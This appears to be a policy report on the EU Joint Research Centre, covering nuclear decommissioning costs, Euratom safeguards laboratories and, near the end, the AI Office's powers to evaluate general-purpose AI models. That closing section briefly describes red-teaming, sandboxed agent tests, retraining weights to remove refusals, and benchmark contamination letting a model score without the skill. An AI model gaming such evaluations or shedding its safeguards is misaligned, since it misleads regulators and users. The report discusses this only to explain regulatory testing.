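Treating and storing waste made up almost 65% of the cost at Ispra in the 2004 estimate. Much of this cost depends on Italy, which had no national repository for radioactive waste. In its 2003 plan, the JRC assumed that one would open in 2012. In 2008 it expected the opening in 2020 at the earliest, according to the European Commission's *Decommissioning of Nuclear Installations and Management of Radioactive Waste* (2009).

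The JRC's other sites can hand their waste to national organisations, but Ispra had to build its own treatment plants and plan a store for up to 12,000 cubic metres of waste. Italy had not settled its rules for accepting waste, so the JRC might later have to repack thousands of containers. Italian law also limited the public's exposure from such work to 10 microsieverts a year, which was 15 to 100 times stricter than the limits in other European countries. The JRC had to reinforce its store to comply.

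The Commission called the Italian rules "unduly strict", though as the owner it had an interest in looser ones. It also admitted that its own purchasing rules left too little room to negotiate complicated contracts and that few qualified local firms submitted bids. By April 2008 the JRC had spent €119.5 million at Ispra instead of the planned €165.6 million, mostly because projects were late.

The JRC has made some progress. It sent heavy water to Canada and most of its unused nuclear material to the United States and France. It also cleaned up the old radiochemistry building, the first nuclear building at Ispra to be fully released from radiation controls.

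The expected completion date has moved from 2018 in the 2004 plan to 2028 and then 2030. The Joint Research Centre's *About NDWM programme* now describes the whole programme as lasting four decades, which would take it to about 2039.

The 2021 regulation sets the present mandate and provides €348 million for the four JRC sites from 2021 to 2027, or about €50 million a year. According to EU Monitor, the JRC has to recover and treat old waste and fuel at Ispra and dismantle the closed facilities, once the Italian authorities give permission. At the current rate, spending €1,880 million would take almost 38 years, so the JRC will need larger budgets to finish by 2039.

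### How Italy took back Ispra-1

Some of the old waste and installations at Ispra belonged wholly or partly to two Italian organisations, the research agency ENEA and the electricity company ENEL. The Commission estimated that dealing with them would cost several tens of millions of euros, but the Italian side did not accept the Commission's list.

Euratom and the Italian government settled the dispute on 27 November 2009. Italy agreed to take responsibility for dismantling the Ispra-1 reactor as compensation for the Italian share of the old waste and installations. It also agreed that all the waste at Ispra would eventually go to the national repository. The settlement limited the JRC's risk of having to repack waste if the Italian rules changed.

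An Italian operator was supposed to receive the licence for the Ispra-1 reactor within a year. By October 2013 it still had not, and the JRC was recording what it spent on keeping the reactor safe. The state company Sogin has since taken on the reactor.

The settlement relieved Euratom of only a small part of the work, because ESSOR and the radioactive laboratories remained the JRC's responsibility. The promise to accept the waste may be worth more, but the JRC cannot benefit from it until Italy has a repository.

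### The gap in the Petten fund

The High Flux Reactor has had a dismantling fund since 1996. Through the reactor's supplementary research programme, the countries that pay for it contribute €0.8 million a year to the fund, which held €23.6 million at the end of 2023.

The JRC asked an independent panel to review its 2022 plan for dismantling the reactor. In February 2025 the panel put the total cost at about €244 million, as the European Commission told the Council and Parliament. The fund therefore covers

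23.6 ÷ 244 ≈ 10%

of the cost. Without interest or inflation, the annual payments would close the gap in

(244 − 23.6) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 275 years.

In practice the payments would probably never close the gap. Even 1% inflation would add about €2.4 million to the cost in the first year, three times the annual payment of €0.8 million. Interest has added little so far. The fund grew by €9.7 million between the end of 2011 and the end of 2023, and twelve payments account for €9.6 million of that. Closing the gap in seven years would take about €31 million a year, while the entire supplementary programme now receives about €6.7 million.

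The Commission has known about the shortfall since at least 2004, when it put the cost at €69 million and expected the fund to cover less than a third of it. The 2012 estimate was not much higher, but it left out demolishing the buildings, cleaning up the land, and looking after the reactor between its shutdown and the transfer of its licence. Some of the later increase may therefore come from including more of the work. The panel's figure could still prove too low, because the amount of waste, the schedule and the required final state of the site are uncertain.

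Even Euratom's basic obligation is unclear. The Commission reads the site agreement as requiring Euratom to return the reactor in the condition in which it received it, a strange standard because the reactor was almost new when Euratom took it over in 1962. On the Commission's reading, the agreement also does not settle who must demolish the buildings and clean up the land.

### What a transfer to the Dutch state would mean

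Because the Dutch and French contributions are fixed, Euratom has to cover the shortfall, in practice from the EU budget, which all 27 member states fund. The other governments therefore help pay to dismantle the reactor, although the supplementary programme has spared them the cost of running it.

The JRC may also have to hold the licence again. Under the Commission's 2013 plan, NRG would remove the fuel and then return the licence to the Commission for the dismantling. This would partly undo the 2005 licence transfer.

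A transfer to the Dutch state could avoid this. NRG PALLAS already holds the licence, knows the reactor and will still be working at Petten, so it would be an obvious choice for the job. But the EU would still have to pay the €244 million. Under the 2021 regulation, a host country can take over the JRC's nuclear liabilities only by voluntary agreement, and the EU must pay all the costs of dismantling and of storing the waste.

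The EU and the Dutch government would above all need to agree on who pays if the work costs more than planned. If the EU reimbursed the actual costs, the Dutch government would have little reason to keep them down. If the EU paid a fixed sum in advance, the Dutch government would take on the risk and presumably ask for well over €244 million. The commitment in the regulation to pay "all costs" seems to favour reimbursement.

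The European Commission wants to settle the matter with all four host countries by the end of 2029, according to its *Ex-ante evaluation of a new instrument* (2025). The Council of the European Union's draft *Council Regulation establishing the Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation and Decommissioning* (2025) seems to require only that talks begin within two years. Host governments have little reason to hurry while the EU remains responsible for the cost.

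### Who benefited and who pays

At Ispra, the Community paid for most of the research and is now paying for the clean-up. Regulators and companies in many countries used the results, so sharing the cost is reasonable. But most of the bill does not come from the most useful work, the LOBI rig and the steel inspection trials, which used no nuclear fuel and so presumably left little radioactive waste. ESSOR left a large reactor to dismantle, and Euratom had built it for a design that nobody bought. Countries that joined the EU in 2004 are helping to pay to dismantle reactors that had closed at least twenty years before they joined.

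The benefits of the High Flux Reactor have been more concentrated, going mainly to hospitals, isotope companies, customers such as EDF, and the Dutch nuclear industry. The Commission said in 2009 that the reactor's users were paying its operating costs and a contribution towards dismantling it, but the contribution has turned out to be far too small.

The users could probably have paid much more. Collecting €244 million over the 28 years from 1996 to 2023 would have taken about €8.7 million a year. The Commission gives a figure of 40 million patient doses from 2020 to 2023, or 10 million a year. If output had always been that high, a charge of about 87 cents a dose would have covered the whole cost, even with nothing from the research customers. Patients in many EU countries have benefited from the isotopes, which is an argument for paying part of the bill from the common budget. But the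 reactor also supplies the rest of the world, and its customers have bought isotopes and irradiations at prices that leave most of the dismantling cost to European taxpayers.

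## Laboratory work for national regulators and for the Commission's own inspectors

Apart from the High Flux Reactor, the nuclear facilities the JRC still uses are mostly laboratories. They mainly serve national regulators and the Commission's safeguards inspectors. The regulators decide whether reactors are safe enough to run, and can take the JRC's advice or ignore it. The inspectors rely on the JRC's measurements, and the Commission can punish a company that breaks the rules.

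### How Euratom gained a say in nuclear safety

The Euratom Treaty has a chapter on protecting people from radiation but none on the safety of nuclear power stations. *Nuclear Safety and Security in Europe*, a chapter in a book on international law, explains that Euratom's policy on nuclear safety began after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, although the treaty gave it no separate legal basis. The Court of Justice later strengthened the legal basis for the policy.

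The main ruling concerned the Convention on Nuclear Safety, an international agreement that followed the accident. When Euratom joined, it had to declare which parts of the convention fell within its powers. The Council's declaration covered only limiting radiation doses and giving the public and neighbouring countries information for emergencies. The Commission thought Euratom's powers went further, and in 1999 it asked the Court to annul that part of the declaration (Case C-29/99).

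According to the judgment published by BAILII, the Commission accepted that Euratom could not regulate the opening and operation of nuclear installations. But it argued that the risk from operating them was a matter of public health, for which Euratom was responsible. The Council agreed that Euratom could protect the public but replied that the member states had kept control of the installations.

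In 2002 the Court ruled largely for the Commission. It reasoned that protecting people from radiation requires controlling its sources, so separating public health from the safety of those sources would be an "artificial distinction". Euratom still cannot authorise anyone to build or run a nuclear plant, but it can pass a law that sets up an authorisation system and obliges the member states to apply it.

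The Commission proposed binding safety rules in 2003, but the governments did not adopt the directive on regulators and licence holders until 2009. The 2014 amendment, which followed the Fukushima accident in Japan, added a common objective that plants should prevent accidents and, if one happens, avoid releases of radioactivity that are large or come too early for emergency measures to work. New plants must meet this objective in full, while older ones must make whatever improvements are reasonably practicable.

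The amendment also strengthened the regulators' independence and introduced joint reviews. At least every six years, the member states examine one safety topic at their own plants and then review one another's findings. The first two topics were ageing and fire protection. The JRC helps the Commission's energy department interpret the directive and observes international reviews of national regulators for the Commission. Neither the Commission nor the JRC can order a reactor to shut down.

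### What regulators get from the JRC

Regulators have their own experts and often a technical support organisation, so the JRC is most useful when it offers something they lack, such as experience of rare faults. The JRC manages the European Clearinghouse, a network that collects and analyses reports of incidents at nuclear plants and publishes studies on particular topics.

Suppose a valve fault happens once in 200 years of reactor operation. A country with two reactors would see it about once a century, but a network covering 100 reactors would see it about every two years. A small country's regulator can therefore learn about the fault before it happens at home. The benefit depends on operators reporting incidents candidly and on regulators acting on the reports.

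The JRC also shares TRANSURANUS, its computer code for fuel rods, with organisations involved in licensing fuel. The code calculates how a rod heats up, swells and presses on its cladding over the years. One part of such a calculation is the temperature difference between the centre of a fuel pellet and its surface, which is roughly

ΔT = q / (4πk)

where q is the heat produced per metre of rod and k is the pellet's thermal conductivity. With 20,000 watts per metre and a conductivity of 3 watts per metre per degree, the centre is about 530 degrees hotter than the surface. Radiation makes the pellet a poorer conductor. If k falls to 2, the difference rises to about 800 degrees. Hotter fuel releases more gas, which raises the pressure inside the rod. A regulator with its own copy of the code can repeat a manufacturer's calculation instead of taking the result on trust.

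Such checks matter for the Russian-designed VVER reactors in Bulgaria, Czechia, Finland, Hungary and Slovakia, whose operators want fuel from other suppliers. Regulators in these countries must confirm that the new fuel is safe. Euratom has given two research projects on this fuel about €10 million each, and the JRC takes part in one of them.

Calculations have to be checked against measurements, some of which come from the hot cells at Karlsruhe, where staff examine used fuel and return it to its owner. Esteban Gran lists reactor companies, waste agencies and regulators' support organisations, including France's IRSN, among the partners. France, Sweden, Belgium, Britain and the Netherlands have similar facilities that could be used instead of the JRC's.

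The JRC's materials laboratories at Petten support the standards engineers use to judge how long a component can stay in service. This continues a role the JRC had in the PISC steel inspection trials, where it did not compete with the people it was testing. The JRC also checks national laboratories that measure radioactivity in the environment. It supplies reference materials to hundreds of them and has run proficiency tests at more than 100 facilities. In a proficiency test, each laboratory measures a sample without knowing the right answer, and the organiser compares the results.

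### From a request to a law: the 2021 report on nuclear power

The JRC's most contested recent nuclear advice went to the Commission itself and concerned the taxonomy, the EU's classification of sustainable investments. An activity qualifies only if it does "no significant harm" to the environment. In 2020 a group of expert advisers could not decide whether nuclear power met this condition, so the Commission asked the JRC for a technical assessment.

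The JRC's report, delivered in 2021, found no scientific evidence that nuclear power does more harm to health or the environment than other ways of generating electricity already in the taxonomy. Two expert groups then reviewed the report for the Commission. The group on radiation protection broadly agreed with it, but the group on health and environmental risks was more critical. It pointed out that doing no more harm than other technologies is not the same as doing no significant harm.

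In 2022 the Commission adopted a law that included nuclear power in the taxonomy as a transitional activity, under certain conditions. The JRC's report provided much of the scientific basis for the law, according to the Commission's *Interim evaluation of the 2021-2025 Euratom research and training programme* (2025). Austria challenged the law, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case in 2025.

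The report affected policy, but opponents of nuclear power objected that the JRC, a research service founded under the Euratom Treaty, was not a neutral judge. The outside reviews only partly resolved this objection, because the Commission had requested the assessment, employed the scientists who wrote it and made the final decision.

Effects on national regulators are harder to trace. The evaluation states that the JRC's fuel research "underpinned" the licensing of fuels and reactors, but it doesn't name a licence. It gives a more specific example from Ukraine. During the war, the JRC made extensive use of its DAPHNE software, which simulates a nuclear plant accident and the spread of radioactivity from it, to assess the risks at Ukrainian power stations.

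### Budgets, staff and evaluations

About 550 people carry out or support the JRC's nuclear research. A third of this work is on nuclear safety, including waste and decommissioning, and 22% is on safeguards and nuclear security. The rest is mainly training, standards, radiation protection and policy advice.

The current Euratom research programme covers 2026 and 2027. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the Research and Training Programme* (2025) gave it €598 million, including about €230 million for the JRC, and barred the Commission from changing the JRC's share. The Council adopted the programme in June 2025 as *Council Regulation (Euratom) 2025/1304* (2025).

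For 2028 to 2032, the Commission wants much more. Its plan is in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the research and training programme* (2025). The JRC would receive €760 million and fission research elsewhere €590 million, as reported in Science|Business' *Commission proposes a five-fold budget increase beyond 2028*. The table compares the three programmes:

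| Programme | JRC's nuclear work | JRC, yearly average | Grants for fission research | Grants, yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2025 | €532 million | €106 million | €261 million | €52 million |
| 2026–2027 (draft figures) | €230 million | €115 million | €115 million | €58 million |
| 2028–2032 (proposed) | €760 million | €152 million | €590 million | €118 million |

The proposal would raise the JRC's yearly budget by about a third and double the grants to other organisations for fission research. The governments must agree unanimously, so the final figures may differ. The presidency of the Council of the European Union has drafted a compromise text, *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the research and training programme*.

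More money would ease the obvious strain on the JRC's nuclear budget. From 2021 to 2025, staff took up 63% of that budget, and buildings and maintenance another 29%. That left 8%, or about €8.3 million a year, for the direct costs of scientific work. This is roughly €15,000 for each of the 550 staff, which is little for a laboratory that handles plutonium. In a shorter report on the same evaluation, the European Commission told the Council and Parliament that energy prices rose sharply in 2022 and 2023 and that budget cuts led to a 20% reduction in staff.

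The Commission's evaluation was favourable overall. Nine independent experts reviewed the JRC's work for it and praised the JRC's training on nuclear and other dangerous materials. Respondents to a public consultation named open access to the JRC's nuclear laboratories as one of the three areas where the JRC added most value. In the same consultation, 64% agreed that the Euratom programme was making progress on nuclear safety, though that question also covered research by other organisations.

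The Commission's own indicators are more mixed. By the end of 2024, four-fifths of the way through the programme, the JRC had held 76 training courses for inspectors and front-line officers, against a target of 50 for the whole period. But it had produced only 97 of a planned 172 outputs with a demonstrable effect on policy, and had delivered 38 technical systems that were in use, against a target of 65. These shortfalls deserve more attention than the training figure, because training is the easiest of the three to count and to deliver on time.

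Evaluators also wanted Euratom research to respond more to regulators' needs, especially on small modular reactors. They suggested setting up user groups that include regulators and their support organisations. In March 2026 the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said the Commission was working closely with regulators and others on the safety of these reactors (European Commission, 2026). The evaluators' advice still suggests that the Joint Research Centre's laboratory work is not central to what regulators do.

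### The Commission's powers over nuclear material

The Commission has far more power in safeguards. Article 77 of the Euratom Treaty makes it responsible for ensuring that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use its owner has declared. This covers all civil nuclear material in the EU, including in France, which has nuclear weapons, but exempts material that a government sets aside for defence. Casteleyn, Duinslaeger and colleagues (2010) point out in *The Euratom Safeguards On-Site Laboratories at the Reprocessing Plants of La Hague* that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not go as far in countries with nuclear weapons.

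Companies must describe their installations to the Commission and keep records of the material they hold. Under Article 81, the Commission's inspectors can enter at any time, see the records and speak to the people who handle the material. If a company refuses, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order. If the case is urgent, it can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards.

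Article 83 provides for four sanctions:

- a warning;
- the withdrawal of benefits such as financial or technical help;
- outside administration of the company for up to four months;
- the removal of some or all of its nuclear material.

The Commission used these powers in 1990, when it put a fuel manufacturer at Lingen in Germany under outside administration after the company had sent uranium to the United States by mistake. The company challenged this in the Court of Justice and lost. The dispute was about control of the material and did not depend on a laboratory measurement.

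### Why the inspectors need accurate measurements

The inspectors' work resembles a financial audit. Over a given period, they calculate how much material is unaccounted for:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

In a factory that handles sealed fuel rods, this mostly means counting the rods. It is much harder in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid and separates out the uranium and plutonium, so the material flows through pipes and tanks, where workers can mix or divide it. The result will almost never be exactly zero, because every measurement has an error.

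Suppose a plant separates 5 tonnes of plutonium a year in 100 batches of 50 kilograms, and each measurement has an error of 1%, or half a kilogram. If the errors are random, some are too high and others too low, and they largely cancel out. The error for the year is then

0.5 kg × √100 = 5 kg

But if the instrument always reads 1% too high, the errors add up:

0.5 kg × 100 = 50 kg

The IAEA assumes that about 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb. A constant error of 1% could therefore hide enough plutonium for several bombs, so removing such errors matters more than making each reading slightly more precise. Reducing the constant error to 0.1% would lower the amount that could be hidden to 5 kilograms a year.

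### The laboratories at La Hague and Sellafield

Europe's two large reprocessing sites were La Hague in France and Sellafield in Britain. CORDIS's *Breakthrough for nuclear safeguards as onsite laboratory is inaugurated in Sellafield* reports that the inspectors used to send their samples away for analysis, and that most of those from Sellafield went to Karlsruhe. Moving plutonium across Europe was slow and expensive. In the early 1990s, after comparing the options, the Commission decided to put a laboratory on each site. Both opened around 2000.

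The energy department, which employs the inspectors, owns the laboratory at La Hague, and the JRC runs it. A sample goes through these steps:

1. Inspectors take it at a chosen point in the plant.
2. JRC analysts measure how much uranium and plutonium it contains, usually with X-rays.
3. The inspectors receive the result and compare it with the plant operator's figure.
4. If the two figures disagree, the analysts measure the sample again with a more accurate method.

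The X-ray method works because uranium absorbs X-rays much more strongly above a certain energy. The size of this jump in absorption shows how much uranium is in the solution. The X-rays also make the uranium and plutonium emit X-rays at energies specific to each element, which gives the ratio of the two. The method does not use up the sample and produces little waste.

The more accurate method is isotope dilution. An analyst adds a spike, which is a precisely known amount of an isotope that is rare in the sample, and a mass spectrometer measures the ratio of the isotope of interest to the spike. If the spike weighs 1 milligram and the ratio is four to one by weight, the sample contained 4 milligrams of the isotope of interest. Losing some of the liquid after mixing does not affect the result, because the ratio stays the same.

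Isotope dilution takes more work, so in 2010 the analysts used it on only about 10% of the samples. They also use it to calibrate the X-ray equipment, which reduces the constant errors in all the other results. Casteleyn and colleagues report that accuracy improved from about 1% at the start to better than 0.1%. However, a later description by the Joint Research Centre gives an uncertainty of about 0.1% for isotope dilution but only "better than 1%" for the X-ray method. The 0.1% figure therefore seems to apply to a minority of samples, including the disputed ones.

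The Sellafield laboratory could deliver results within 48 hours, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Euratom opens UK laboratory*, and the one at La Hague takes a few days. This is fast enough that if a result looks wrong, the inspectors can ask for another sample while the material is still in the plant. Working on site also makes samples harder to swap or tamper with, because the operator handles them as little as possible.

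The laboratories have analysed fewer samples than they could have. Areva's *Inauguration of the Analytical On-Site Laboratory at La Hague* describes robots there that could analyse more than 1,500 samples a year. CORDIS's *JRC's onsite nuclear safety labs mark 10th anniversary* reports that the JRC was analysing about 800 a year in 2010. By the JRC's count, La Hague has handled around 15,000 samples in just over two decades, or roughly 700 a year.

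Two or three analysts travel to La Hague each week for about 45 weeks of the year. That is 90 to 135 weeks of work, or two to three full-time jobs, so most of the cost is probably in the building, the equipment and the support from Karlsruhe. Casteleyn and colleagues list cost-effectiveness among the laboratory's advantages, which is plausible because the alternative was to transport hundreds of radioactive samples a year. Japan used La Hague as the model for the laboratory at its Rokkasho reprocessing plant.

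At fuel factories in Juzbado in Spain and Västerås in Sweden, JRC staff use portable equipment to measure uranium during the inspectors' annual stocktaking. The remaining samples go to Karlsruhe, including swipes, which are pieces of cloth that inspectors wipe over surfaces to pick up dust. A mass spectrometer can measure the enrichment of a single uranium particle a few thousandths of a millimetre across, which may reveal work that a company never declared.

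### What Brexit changed

Britain left both the EU and Euratom in 2020, and the Commission's inspectors stopped checking British sites at the end of that year. Under the withdrawal agreement, Britain took ownership of Euratom's safeguards equipment in the country and agreed to reimburse the EU for it. The EU's diplomatic service now mentions only the La Hague laboratory in its list of the JRC's work for the inspectors (EEAS, *EU Contributions to Safeguards*, 2022).

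The Office for Nuclear Regulation took over the inspections, as described in its *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* (2025). Before the change, the UK government (2018) estimated that a domestic system as thorough as Euratom's would cost a net £63 million over ten years, within a range of £53 million to £74 million. The estimate gives some idea of what a country saves by sharing the work, but it covers the whole system, including inspectors and record-keeping, so it does not show what the Sellafield laboratory was worth.

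Euratom lost less in practice than it might have, because Sellafield stopped reprocessing fuel in 2022 and the laboratory would soon have had fewer samples anyway, although the site still stores a large amount of plutonium. But Brexit revealed a risk of building shared facilities next to the plants they serve, since a laboratory at Karlsruhe could have gone on working for the remaining members.

### Why safeguards made better use of the laboratories

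The inspectors have made better use of the JRC's laboratories than the regulators have. They need measurements to carry out a legal duty, and they send a steady flow of samples. They always ask much the same question, whether the material matches the declaration, so analysts can improve one method for decades and show how much more accurate it has become. The energy department also has formal agreements with the JRC that set out the services the department needs.

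National regulators ask more varied questions than the Commission's inspectors do, and they can usually ask someone else first. The JRC often has to find projects that might interest them and persuade them to use the results. Its advice is most valuable when many countries need to pool something, such as reports of rare incidents, or want a referee that belongs to none of them.

There is also a case for the work done for regulators. Regulators choose whether to use TRANSURANUS or the Clearinghouse, so their continued interest is some evidence of quality. Inspectors at La Hague have little choice of laboratory and might put up with a mediocre one for years. Many more people also use the results of safety research. The benefit of safeguards is hard to observe, because when inspectors find no plutonium missing, they may have deterred a theft or nobody may have been planning one.

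Even so, the case for an in-house laboratory is stronger in safeguards than in work such as studying corroded pipes, because national laboratories that check nuclear material have a conflict of interest. France's atomic energy commission has laboratories that can do similar analyses. But the French state controls the company that runs La Hague, so other countries might not trust a French government laboratory to check the plutonium there.

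### What protects a result from the people who use it

The inspectors and the analysts work for the Commission, which could in principle press the laboratory to find a discrepancy that justified a sanction, or to overlook one that would embarrass a government. Several safeguards make this difficult, at least for the measurements.

The inspectors, not the laboratory, choose the samples and decide what the results mean. The laboratory is accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, so outside assessors examine its methods, records, staff training and impartiality. The JRC also takes part in comparisons in which many laboratories measure the same material. *The Joint Research Centre's Expertise in Nuclear Safeguards Sample Analysis* (2025) reports consistently top results in these comparisons, and the JRC puts its laboratory among the best 5%. These are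 the JRC's own descriptions, but a laboratory that regularly distorted its results would have trouble scoring well on samples whose true values it did not know.

The plant operator provides another check, because it measures the same material for its own records and so would notice a false result and could dispute it. If the Commission imposed a sanction, the operator could go to the Court of Justice, which can review the penalty in full. A small plutonium sample in a sealed bottle is also good evidence, because another laboratory can remeasure it.

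Few of these protections apply to safety advice. There is no reference sample for checking whether nuclear power does significant harm, and scientists can disagree about it without anyone having made a measurement error. The draft of the current Euratom programme calls for the JRC's evidence to be both "independent" and "customer-driven". These aims are easy to reconcile when the customer wants to know the weight of plutonium in a bottle, but harder to reconcile when the customer hopes for a particular answer.

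Some countries accept a close link between experts and enforcers in safety too. In 2025 France merged most of IRSN, its technical support organisation, into the nuclear regulator. The government expected faster decisions, but many of the experts feared they would no longer be able to publish opinions the regulator disliked. For safeguards, the Commission has an arrangement between merger and full separation: it employs both the experts and the inspectors but keeps them in separate departments.

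The Commission could still fail to act on what the laboratory finds. A company can challenge a sanction in court, but if the Commission dropped a suspicious case, outsiders would probably never know, because the results are confidential. The best protection is a second inspectorate. In Spain and Sweden, IAEA inspectors work alongside the Commission's and see the measurements. Their role is more limited in France, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require a nuclear-weapon state to open all its civil plants to them. La Hague, where the Commission has its most important laboratory, therefore has less outside supervision than a Spanish fuel factory.

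## How the EU tests AI models itself, 2023 to 2026

In nuclear safeguards, the European Commission both checks companies and punishes them. Since August 2026 it has had a similar double role for general-purpose AI models, through its AI Office. The Office can demand information from the companies that make these models, test the models, and ask a company to take a dangerous one off the EU market. In the first four months of this role, it sent requests for information and was still deciding who should do most of the testing.

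### Which models the rules cover

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks competently, such as writing software, translating a contract and answering questions about chemistry. Developers build models into products, which the AI Act calls AI systems. A chatbot is an AI system, and the model inside it produces the answers.

The strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. With 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a company would reach this threshold after

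10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The number of calculations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. The Commission can therefore classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

A company that puts a model with systemic risk on the market, known as the model's provider, must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. They are therefore responsible for most of the testing, and the AI Office mainly has to judge whether they have done it well.

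### What an evaluation can show

The simplest model evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. In red-teaming, people try to make the model misbehave. Evaluators can also test a model as an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser, and a long task, such as breaking into a dummy computer network. Because an agent like this could do real damage, they run it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other computers.

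A clean result proves less than it may seem to. Suppose a model refuses n dangerous requests in a row. At 95% confidence, the share of such requests that it would grant could still be as high as about 3/n. After 1,000 refusals, this limit is

3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%.

If people made 10 million similar requests a day, the model might still grant 30,000 of them. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million attempts, and users would still try things testers had not thought of. When evaluators should stop depends on how bad the harm could be and what further tests would cost. The JRC and the AI Office published a joint paper on this question of proportion in *Science* in 2026.

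### Article 92 step by step

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office run its own evaluations. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendments left Article 92 unchanged. The current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out a procedure that also draws on the articles before and after it:

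1. The Commission usually starts by requesting documents and other information from the provider. It sets a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
2. If the answers are not enough to show whether the provider complies with the Act, the Office may evaluate the model. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk in order to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, whether or not it has asked for information first.
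3. The Office consults the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Board cannot veto the evaluation.
4. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.
5. The Commission requests access to the model, giving its reasons and a deadline. The provider has to comply or risk a fine.
6. The Office runs the tests, or the Commission appoints independent experts to run them.
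7. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission may request measures to reduce it. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A scientific panel can start this process with a formal alert. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026, and they serve in a personal capacity. To issue an alert, the panel must have reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level and must explain why. The Office then decides whether to investigate.

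The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

### What access the Commission can demand

The Commission can request access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An ordinary API gives an evaluator roughly the same access as a paying customer. That is enough to run a benchmark, but it may not show what the model could do without its safeguards.

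Access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training, allows deeper testing. An evaluator with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests and then test its knowledge. Article 92 does not mention weights, but the Commission's draft of the detailed rules mentioned both weights and infrastructure, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The draft also allowed safeguards to keep evaluations confidential.

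The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). According to their preamble on EUR-Lex, the Commission must specify the technical means, components and conditions of access in each request. Providers therefore know what they must hand over, but the AI Office has to decide what it needs before it has seen the model properly. If it guesses wrong, it will presumably have to make a second request.

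Article 92 does not let officials enter a company's premises, which Euratom's safeguards inspectors can do at any time. The July amendments gave the Office powers of inspection only for certain AI systems, mainly those whose makers also built the underlying model. The leading model companies all sell chatbots, so the Office may be able to inspect their premises under the rules for systems. It can also recover the full cost of supervising a system whose maker broke the rules. Article 92 has no such provision for models, so the Commission will presumably pay for its own evaluations.

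The AI Office is not a separate legal entity, and under the Act every mention of the Office means the Commission. The same institution can therefore order a test, carry it out, interpret the result and impose a fine, though the company can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice.

### Article 84 and the idea of a shared test laboratory

Article 84 is the part of the Act closest to creating an EU test laboratory. It obliges the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" but sets no deadline. The July amendments kept its wording.

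The main tasks of these structures, set by a 2019 regulation on product safety checks, are to test products at the authorities' request and to develop new methods of analysis. Article 84 of the AI Act also requires them to give independent technical or scientific advice to the AI Board, the Commission and the national authorities that police AI products. The 2019 regulation lets the Commission designate one of its own laboratories or a public laboratory in a member state, so a JRC laboratory could qualify.

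Article 84 mostly serves the national authorities. Article 92 does not oblige the AI Office to use a support structure when it evaluates a general-purpose model, although the Office could ask one for advice. Designating a laboratory as a support structure would not give it the staff and equipment it would need to help much with the most capable models.

The July amendments took a different approach for high-risk AI systems that need an outside assessment before they go on sale. The AI Office is now responsible for assessing those it supervises, but the Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which are organisations that governments have approved to test products. The provider pays the notified body directly, which spares the EU budget. Because the Commission assigns the work, a company cannot simply choose the most lenient tester. If a notified body does the job badly, the Commission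 can withdraw the delegation at once.

### The JRC's work on algorithms and models

The JRC began testing algorithms for regulators before the AI Act existed. In April 2023 it opened the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, with staff in Seville, Ispra and Brussels. The centre helps the Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Its researchers study how the largest platforms recommend videos or rank search results, and other Commission staff decide whether a platform has broken the law. The JRC's analysts and the safeguards inspectors divide their work in a similar way.

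In 2025 the JRC published several studies on questions about general-purpose models that the AI Office had to answer before it could apply the Act, such as how to measure a model's generality and when a modified model counts as a new one. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson and colleagues at the JRC, reviewed about 100 studies of benchmarks. It found problems such as poor documentation and test questions that had leaked into the training data, which can let a model score highly without having the skill being tested.

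This research is useful to a regulator, who must decide how much to trust a provider's results. But it is mostly desk work and does not show that the JRC could test a new model from a leading company.

The AI Office gained some practical experience in July 2025, when it joined government institutes from several countries in testing AI agents. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led those on cybersecurity. The partners mainly wanted to improve their methods, not to rank the models. The exercise was a good way to learn, but the Office was one partner among several and worked without the pressure of a legal case.

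### Staff, contracts and computers

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave these figures in a parliamentary answer before the enforcement powers took effect. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that she also said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

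*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower figure for the evaluation unit, 36 people in late July. The two figures probably describe the same unit on different dates, or with and without some group such as temporary staff. Alternatively, 36 of the 40-odd people may work on evaluations while the rest do other safety work. Either way, a few dozen people have to supervise the safety of every model with systemic risk on the EU market, as well as draft legal requests and read the replies.

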